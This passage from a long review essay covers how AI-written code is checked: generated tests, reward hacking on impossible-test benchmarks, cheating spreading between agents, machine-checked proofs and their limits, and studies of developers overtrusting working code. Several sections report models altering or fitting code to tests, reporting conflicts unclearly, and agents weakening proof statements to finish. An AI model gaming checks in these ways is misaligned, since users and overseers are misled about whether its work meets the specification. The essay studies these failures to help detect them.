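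Another remedy is to have a different model write the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared this with starting a new conversation with the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from specifications, and tests for them. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first one's conversation or tests, then wrote new tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. GPT-5.5 separately did the same. The table shows how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught.

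| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the conversation where it wrote the code | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a new conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

One specification required that a key used to prevent duplicate payments belong to the user, not to a login session. The first copy of Claude implemented this correctly but wrote no test for it, so its tests still passed after a planted fault tied the key to the session. Those tests had detected about 95% of the mutants, so the mutation score was little indication of the missing test.

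The advantage of a new conversation rests on few cases, since the two copies of Claude got different results on only 12 of the 46 faults. Because GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, one pair of models can't show that a different provider never helps. Claude's original programs were all correct, so the study could not test the more serious case where a model misreads the specification and repeats the misreading in its tests.

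The tests from the new conversation would also have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after Sion and April allowed for a defect in their own software. Most of the genuinely wrong tests demanded something the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the computer can't encode. Working from the specification did reveal some of these gaps, because the model listed open questions before it saw the code.

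### Agents that stop when their own tests pass

An agent can also have a good specification and stop consulting it. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave three coding agents 307 written descriptions, with no existing code or tests. The logs of one agent, OpenHands, show that it wrote its own tests and submitted its program once they passed, without rechecking the stated requirements. Its revisions mostly fixed practical problems, such as a server that would not start.

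With the same GPT-5.4 model, OpenHands produced code that was both correct and secure in 6.4% of cases and Codex did so in 15.6%, so the success rate depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. Some of the failures seem unfair. In 14 of the 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues inspected, the program did the right calculation but returned the answer in a form the benchmark did not expect, and the descriptions did not specify the form.

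The security failures are better evidence. In nine of ten cases involving hostile input, the program contained a protective check, but the check covered too few attacks. If an agent tests such a check only against the attacks it was written to block, the check will pass. Kimi-K3's tests of its settings importer had the same weakness. The researchers limit their conclusion to tasks that start without existing code, since an existing project would usually have other tests the agent could run.

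### Tests that no correct program can pass

A model can make a test pass without doing what the user asked, by changing the test or by writing code that fits the test and ignores the specification. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to measure on ordinary tasks, because a test can pass whether or not the model did what the user asked.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that ambiguity by altering the tests in contest problems and SWE-bench tasks to contradict the description. In the leap-year example, the description would state the full calendar rule and a test would require 1900 to be a leap year. Every correct function fails that test, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. The researchers told models to follow the description when it conflicted with the tests and to report the conflict, so the ideal score is zero. For the SWE-bench tasks,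 they also checked that neither the original fix nor the unchanged code could pass the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks that had one altered answer, but only 2.9% of the equivalent contest problems. On another set of contest problems, its cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Allowing the model to hand the task to a person lowered its cheating rate on one set of SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

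*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tests current models on 20 small Python tasks written on the same principle. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict, among cheating attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
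| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | none |

Some of the behavior counted as cheating might have been a choice between conflicting instructions. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so a model that followed the tests might have been obeying the second instruction over the first. When they added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

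The confusion doesn't excuse the unclear reports, because in 97% of the cheating attempts the model's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict. Only 30% of the reports explained the conflict clearly, and none of Gemini 3.6 Flash's did. A user who is correctly told that all the tests pass would still be wrong to conclude that the program follows the specification.

Models also take shortcuts on tasks they could solve honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that shortcuts generally became more common with successive model releases. In one comparison of 104 tasks with apparent passes, the shortcut rate rose from 1.9% for GPT-5.1 to 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the rate was only 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. These rates depend partly on how many loopholes each benchmark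 has, so they don't measure a fixed trait of the model.

A model can cheat so often on a test that its score becomes meaningless. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR tried to estimate the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

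### How one accepted shortcut spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so they can copy a shortcut that passes a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using contest problems from ImpossibleBench. Each agent was told not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and could abandon the task and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, most of which the automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

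When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the "accepted" label. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied a cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. A likely reason is that the cheat showed them a method that worked when every honest solution failed the test. Warnings from honest teammates helped much more if they came before the check had accepted the cheat. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the code had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labelled as accepted.

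About four-fifths of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. The other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its attempts. This result may not hold for all Claude models or settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the experiments began with a cheat the researcher had planted, and nobody has measured how often a first cheat appears in real projects.

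One sentence in the instructions could lead to that first cheat. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Ozer and Nti's instructions contained a similar sentence, which may help explain the high cheating rates they reported.

### When generated tests find real bugs

Generated tests can still find faults that people overlook if the model has enough information. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared generated and human-written tests on real bugs from Python projects. When the model had relevant context from the project, its tests detected four times as many faults as general-purpose human tests, with nearly the same coverage. The comparison may favour the models, because bugs recorded in a project's history are often ones that its human tests had missed.

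Sion and April describe two systems that Meta has used to generate tests. TestGen-LLM keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, and most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. ACH plants faults of a chosen kind and has a model write tests that detect them. These methods are best suited to code that already works. A test that records the leap-year function's present answers will protect it from later mistakes if the function is correct, but will preserve the error if it is wrong. Engineers' willingness to accept such tests is therefore good evidence that the tests help prevent new bugs, but weaker evidence that they reveal existing ones.

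A test can usually find existing bugs only if its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the code. That answer can come from an older version of the code, as it did for Bun, or from a specification that covers the case. Some tests, such as those that check for crashes, hardly need an expected answer, because a program that crashes on a damaged file has a fault whatever the right output would have been. This is why Bun's team could test its parsers with generated input.

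A team also has to look at the tests that fail instead of discarding them. Across the three projects that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, 626 tests revealed a planted fault and 4,763 failed both with and without the fault. A developer who investigated every failure on the faulty code would have found a real fault about one time in nine. A model can help to sort out the false alarms. In Sion and April's study, the model that wrote the programs received many invalid failure reports and was allowed to dispute them, and none of its programs became incorrect as a result.

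## Code that comes with a machine-checked proof

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought of. Lorica (2026) adds in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* that somebody has to state the property precisely, and that the proof holds only for inputs its assumptions cover.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Here is the leap-year function in Lean, with a theorem about it:

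```lean
def isLeap (year : Nat) : Bool :=
  year % 4 == 0

theorem isLeap_spec (year : Nat) :
    isLeap year = true ↔ year % 4 = 0 := by
  simp [isLeap]
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, and the double arrow means "exactly when". The theorem states that, for every year, the function returns true exactly when the year is divisible by four. The last line is the proof, which runs a search tool called `simp` that replaces `isLeap` with its definition and simplifies until both sides are the same.

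Lean's `simp` tool has to produce a complete proof with every step written out. Lean's kernel, a small program, then accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under a few fixed rules, so Lean does not rely on `simp` being right. The kernel is a type checker with much richer types than most programming languages have. A theorem is a type, and the kernel checks that the proof is a value of that type.

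It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Unlike an invented package name, which an attacker can turn into a real package, an invalid step can't be made valid later. The rejection can also help the model repair its proof. Fang (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an agent use Rocq, another proof assistant, which shows exactly what remains to be proved when an attempt fails. The agent could use this information to repair its proofs, whereas the same setup with a different tool, Dafny, never completed the verification.

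A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. Lean (2026), a presentation by the language's developers, lists several independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a second kernel can recheck a proof the first accepted.

People also need to check the proof's axioms and the statement of the theorem. An author can add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom makes anything provable. The theorem may also differ from the one people wanted. Anthropic checked both when Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. People can therefore believe the result without reading the whole proof.

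For the statement as written, then, the false-pass rate is close to zero, which no compiler or ordinary test suite can match.

### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of C.

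In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification no longer requires years of expert effort. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. OSS-Fuzz tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and looking for crashes.

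To fuzz a library, someone first writes a small test program that passes an input to it. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these programs into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

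Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs for Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction.

A program that can crash can't be validly proved crash-free, so Claude had to fix some of the libraries first. OpenNET reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its storage. The theorem for such a library covers only the patched version, so it gives no assurance to anyone still running the old one.

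The table sets out the limits of a typical theorem.

| What the theorem covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The test programs built from each library | Other programs that use the library differently |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A program that does one thing at a time | Programs with several threads |
| Machine code for RISC-V processors, with all library code built in | Other processors, and programs that load shared libraries when they start |
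| A mathematical description of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Faults in the hardware or the real operating system |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause none of these |

The fourth row excludes most real use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a C library that programs load when they start. The proofs used a simpler C library, musl, and don't carry over because a compiler produces different machine code for each kind of processor. As an indication of the extra work involved, Leip reports that the musl routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the glibc routine his team had to analyse on x86 has 316.

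At the end of October, Leip's team at the security firm Zellic, working with V12, published a proof about one complete x86 program. The proof still assumes a particular processor and that every request to the operating system for memory succeeds. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc startup.

The Anthropic project took a few weeks, but comparing that with seL4's 20 person-years makes the project look better than it should, because the seL4 proof established much more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The Anthropic project's no-crash theorem would hold even for a library that decoded every image upside down. It would also hold for the archive importer that saves files outside its folder, since the importer finishes without an error.

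Claude also proved two stronger results. The first is that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. The second is that a new interpreter for part of the Python language is equivalent to a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The second proof is useful only if the description matches the real CPython, so the team tested this by running more than 1.7 million generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

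Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in the outcome, but this matters less than usual because anyone with Rocq can recheck a published proof. Anthropic has published only part of the material, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes. It has also released specifications for some programs that Claude couldn't prove correct, so the 239 are the successes, not a random sample.

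### A valid proof of the wrong specification

The theorem about `isLeap` is true, and Lean accepts its proof, but the function is still wrong about 1900. The specification repeats the function's error, just as tests can when a model writes them from faulty code, and a program can always be proved to meet a specification that copies it.

The correct specification uses the full calendar rule, where `∧` means "and" and `∨` means "or":

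```lean
isLeap year = true ↔
  year % 4 = 0 ∧ (year % 100 ≠ 0 ∨ year % 400 = 0)
```

No proof of this exists for the faulty function. An agent that has to finish the proof can correct the function, but it can also add an assumption:

```lean
theorem isLeap_spec (year : Nat)
    (h : 1901 ≤ year ∧ year ≤ 2099) :
    isLeap year = true ↔
      year % 4 = 0 ∧ (year % 100 ≠ 0 ∨ year % 400 = 0)
```

This theorem is true and has a proof. It also looks more careful than the first one because it contains the century rule. A reviewer who skips the second line will think the function handles 1900. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification does this kind of work for clients, warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

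Some assumptions can never be true, and anything can be proved from them. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark that gives models deliberately false mathematics to translate into Lean. One claim was that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model translated it correctly except that it declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the false claim became provable. Every specially trained translation model in the study made silent changes like this, and the models that were best at translating true statements did it most.

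Such errors are common even without a trap. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both percentages are of all the translations, about a third of those that compiled had a different meaning from the original.

A proof can also be about the wrong program. The theorem above concerns a function written in Lean. If the real function is in Python, somebody has to translate it, and a mistake in translation leaves a valid proof about code that nobody runs. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little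 to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models in that benchmark, SysMoBench, nearly 100% of descriptions had correct syntax, but they matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

Proving theorems about compiled code, as Anthropic and Zellic did, avoids this translation because the theorem is about the file that the processor runs. It also removes the need to trust the compiler. But the proof depends on a correct description of the processor and the operating system.

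### Faults in verified software

Researchers have found bugs in verified software, mostly outside the part that the proof covers. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several machines), all of which had machine-checked proofs. Most of the bugs were where the proved code met unproved software or relied on a false assumption, and none was in the proved protocols. A 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, found bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation steps.

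More recently, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes setting Claude to attack it. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up. Claude ran about 106 million fuzzing attempts over 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

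It did find two other faults. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive records each file's size, and the program tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's size. A 156-byte archive with an enormous recorded file size made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second fault was in Lean itself. When a Lean program needs space for *n* bytes, the runtime (the supporting code that every Lean program uses) adds 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum overflows to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and copies the data past the end of them. This affected every version of Lean up to April 2026. The proofs about lean-zip were still valid, but they assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

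The fuzzing results are good evidence that the proof did what it was supposed to do. But an attacker can exploit bugs outside the proved part. Anyone running lean-zip on archives from strangers was exposed to both faults, and couldn't have learned of either from the label "verified".

The Ethereum Foundation describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, software that produces short mathematical evidence that a computation ran correctly. Formal verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of it. The foundation's review then described both known limitations and previously unreported gaps. It recommended that security specialists explain more clearly what a verification covers.

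### When the model writes the specification too

Most benchmarks for verified code avoid the specification problem by supplying the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the 2025 vericoding benchmark in this group, since the model is given a formal specification in Lean, Dafny or Verus (a tool for Rust) and has to write a program and a proof. A good score shows that the model can satisfy a specification but doesn't show whether it can write one.

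Two benchmarks from May 2025 give the model a plain-language description and ask for a formal specification, a program and a proof. *CLEVER* (2025) has 161 problems based on HumanEval, each with a human-written specification. The model has to write its own specification without seeing that one and then prove the two equivalent, and it also has to write a program and prove it correct. When the benchmark came out, no model could complete more than one problem from start to finish.

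Models have become much better since. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reran the benchmark a year later with Claude Code. According to a summary on the research website ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and 81.3% also passed CLEVER's own test of equivalence. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Claude was wrong, because two specifications can both be reasonable readings of a vague description without being equivalent. But only the lower figure is based on a machine check, while the higher one depends on someone's judgement of what the description meant.

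*VERINA* (2025) instead checks whether a specification is sound, meaning it accepts no wrong results, and complete, meaning it accepts all the right ones. An automatic prover tries to settle both questions first, but according to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, it rarely succeeds, and the benchmark then falls back on tests. So the specification is usually judged by the same kind of evidence that the proof was meant to replace. On the parts of both benchmarks confirmed as correct, agents built on Claude Code did best, followed closely by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic.

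These results come from short exercises with well-known answers, and the 46% from SysMoBench is probably a better guide to large existing systems. Asking another model to review the specification helps only partly. In a study of specifications for Verus that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. The models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

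### Whether a short specification is easier to review

People who work on verification answer much of this well by pointing out that somebody has to check something, and that a specification is much shorter than the code and proofs people would otherwise have to check. Leip adds that the other trusted parts, such as the proof checker and the description of the processor, take work only once, because every later proof can reuse them.

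The largest recent example supports him up to a point. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's agents proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal, a messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Nobody has to read the proof, but the 26,000 lines it depends on are three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the result.

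A very short specification can be hard to review too, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. The main theorem about lean-zip, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, fits in four lines and is easy to understand. It would still be true if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, although the program would then save no space. (lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method itself.) Lorica describes a real omission of this kind, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The modified database passed all the tests, and it would also have been proved correct if the specification had not mentioned storage.

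The reply works best where people agreed on the specification before anyone wrote the program. Cryptography is the clearest case, because published standards define what each algorithm must produce. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models, has a Lean specification for every algorithm. Proofs show that each algorithm's machine-level code matches its specification and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. The developers can therefore let a model optimise the code as aggressively as it can.

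Translating code between languages is also well suited to proof, because the old program can serve as the reference, as it did for Bun. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads a Rocq program and generates the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. Nobody has to write that specification by hand, but the translation will reproduce any mistakes in the original.

Elsewhere, writing the specification is most of the work. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, its developers have to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, what happens if memory runs out, and which operations must not be interrupted. A proof checker can't verify that these design decisions suit the users.

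Nobody can write a full specification for some software. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines but no formula. Business software is similarly hard to specify because it depends on rules that everybody takes for granted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls violations of such implicit rules logic bugs, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The LocalAI function that would read any file on the server broke a rule of this kind. A proof could show that the code follows that rule for every input, but only if the specification included it.

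Developers can still prove particular properties of such software, for example that no customer pays twice for the same order. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved and the parts they still take on trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". He is optimistic about the technique but thinks its results are harder to judge than those of testing. Anyone can run a program to see a reported bug, but a reader has to understand the definitions in a proof to know what it means.

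That was less of a problem when such proofs were rare. Specialists reviewed the claims about seL4 and CompCert at length, and others built on the work and found bugs in the process. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far faster than the number of people able to review the specifications has grown.

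## Whether code that runs makes people check less

Every check leaves some errors for people to find. A weak check does further harm if it makes them look less carefully. Willison warned of a similar effect from tidy code, but the claim needs evidence from studies of users. Those studies would have to show that users trust generated code more than its quality warrants and that they check it less once it compiles or runs. They would also have to show that the successful run is the reason, rather than tidy style, a fluent explanation or a lack of time.

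A developer can reasonably read a program less closely after it passes a test suite with a low false-pass rate, but a successful compile justifies almost no reduction in scrutiny.

### Confidence in code that works

The best-known evidence of misplaced trust comes from a 2022 study by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* In the study, 33 people had an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 others worked without one. Most participants were students, and everyone could search the web. The table shows how many answers were secure.

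| Task | Secure, with the assistant | Secure, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

It is easy to introduce the same flaw in the folder task as in the archive importer. The assistant's code often checked that a path began with the name of the permitted folder, but not whether the path led somewhere inside that folder.

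The group without the assistant was so small that each person counted for seven percentage points. Some differences on single tasks were statistically significant, but the assistant's overall effect fell just short of significance after adjustment for experience (p = 0.056).

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, their average trust was 4.0 out of 5, against 1.5 for those who wrote secure code, though the 1.5 is rough because it comes from only four people. Trust may have made people careless, but people who knew more about security may also have been more sceptical and better at the task.

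People can stop looking for faults once a program works, as one participant did. The assistant's code for signing a message lacked an import statement. The participant saw the error message, added the import, wrote some tests of whether the code worked, and submitted it when they passed. The code was insecure, which none of those tests could have revealed.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect on security. They had 58 students write functions for a shopping list in C, half of them with a Codex assistant. Their main question was whether the assistant increased the number of severe flaws per line by more than 10%, a limit borrowed from medical research. They could rule out an increase that large for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

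The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues found no clear difference on their own C task either, and Sandoval and colleagues compared the students' code, not their confidence in it. *Lost at C* also shows that passing tests can reveal little about security. Functions that passed the supplied tests averaged 2.24 severe flaws with the assistant and 2.14 without, about the same as the 2.21 and 2.09 for all functions that compiled. One student accepted a suggestion unchanged. The code passed the basic tests, even though a long item name would have made it write past the end of its storage.

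In a newer experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional freelance developers did two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. On the harder task, giving an application access to a user's Gmail account, 91% of those with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without. Those with Copilot finished in 23 minutes on average, compared with 62 minutes for those without.

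None of the working solutions to either task was fully secure, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Developers recognised that their solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 cases, 3 with Copilot and 8 without. The difference was not statistically significant, and developers in both groups overrated their code's security. The standard was demanding, since it included protections that nobody added. But the result suggests that some of the overconfidence comes from having a program that works, and that people have one more often when they use generated code.

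Beginners seem especially prone to checking less when code runs. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites research on an "illusion of competence", in which novices greatly overestimated how well they understood generated code. It adds that spreadsheet users had long overestimated the correctness of automatically produced values, so the problem is older than language models. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which beginners accepted generated code without validating it. Coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding, according to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). The harm to understanding is a concern because people who don't understand a program can hardly judge it except by running it.

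### Checking after the tests pass

The most direct evidence that passing tests make people check less comes from developers who supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identified four rules of thumb that developers use to save effort when they review an agent's work. One is that passing tests guarantee correct code. Developers took a pass as a sign that the agent had done its job and used failures to decide which parts to examine, which directs their attention away from faults the tests don't cover. Another is that the agent has followed its plan, so some developers check the plan instead of the code. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common these habits are.

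*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much people check, based on a survey of 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, and 38% said they relied on automated tests when reviewing. Over two-thirds agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

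Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when agents asked permission to do things while writing it, such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an approved action installs a malicious package, reviewing the finished program comes too late to prevent the installation.

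People who review others' code describe themselves as much stricter. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 reviewers the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through all critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
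| Would block a change with a part they could not verify in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |

Nearly two-thirds of the reviewers (64.9%) trusted AI-written changes less at the outset, and only 15.0% said they would trust the AI's output on difficult logic if the tests passed. If the reviewers act as they say, passing tests would mislead few of them.

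Records from GitHub are less reassuring. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Human-written pull requests in the same projects were more likely to get direct feedback from a person. These results don't necessarily contradict the survey, because Rahman and colleagues asked how people judge a change once they are reviewing it, while Duma and colleagues also counted changes that received no review. Even when no review was recorded, the developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code before submitting it.

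Other studies suggest that developers do some of their checking later instead of skipping it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers readily accepted a model's suggestions but eventually kept only 52% of them. Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking first but also interrupted it more often. These studies don't separate code that had run from code that hadn't, so they can't show whether a successful run changed how carefully people checked.

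### Whether the successful run is the cause

No published experiment appears to have varied only whether the code compiles or passes its tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which draws on the same 239 reviewers as *Plausible Is Not Enough*, told respondents to assume that every change had passed the automatic checks, so it can't show what difference a pass makes. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same faulty program, with the same style, explanation and time limit, and telling only half of them, truthfully, that it compiles and passes its visible tests. The experimenter could then compare how long people spent reading, how many found the fault and how many accepted the program. Attention checks, which *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) uses to measure how critically people engage with code completions, might also help.

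The closest experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed a proposed revision to a person or an AI, but not whether the code ran. The 385 participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no detectable effect. The lack of a label effect is a reason for caution about surveys in which reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. The effect of complexity suggests that people are more likely to accept a wrong answer when checking it takes more effort.

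The evidence on time pressure is weaker. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 people as they reviewed patches with different priorities. Priority changed how they reviewed the code and how good they thought it was, but not whether they chose to reuse it.

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) examines the comments in generated code, and *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) examines the explanations that accompany an AI's review. The second paper notes that its participants had no stake in the code, a limitation shared by most of these experiments. Developers may be more careful when a mistake would harm a real project.

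People might check code less when it runs successfully, because they have one less reason to look. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study of 22 professional analysts who checked data analyses written by an AI. The analysts first asked what the tool had done, then asked whether the results made sense when something looked off. An error message is an obvious sign that something is off, and the leap-year function never produces one. But running a program can also lead people to check more, because it gives them something to inspect.

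There is good evidence that people overrate working code, and that some developers treat passing tests as a reason to read less. It is plausible that seeing code work gives people false assurance and so makes them check less, but the evidence doesn't establish this or show how large the effect is. The case is stronger for passing tests than for compiling, because the developers who described reading less were talking about tests.

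### Why developers distrust code they don't check

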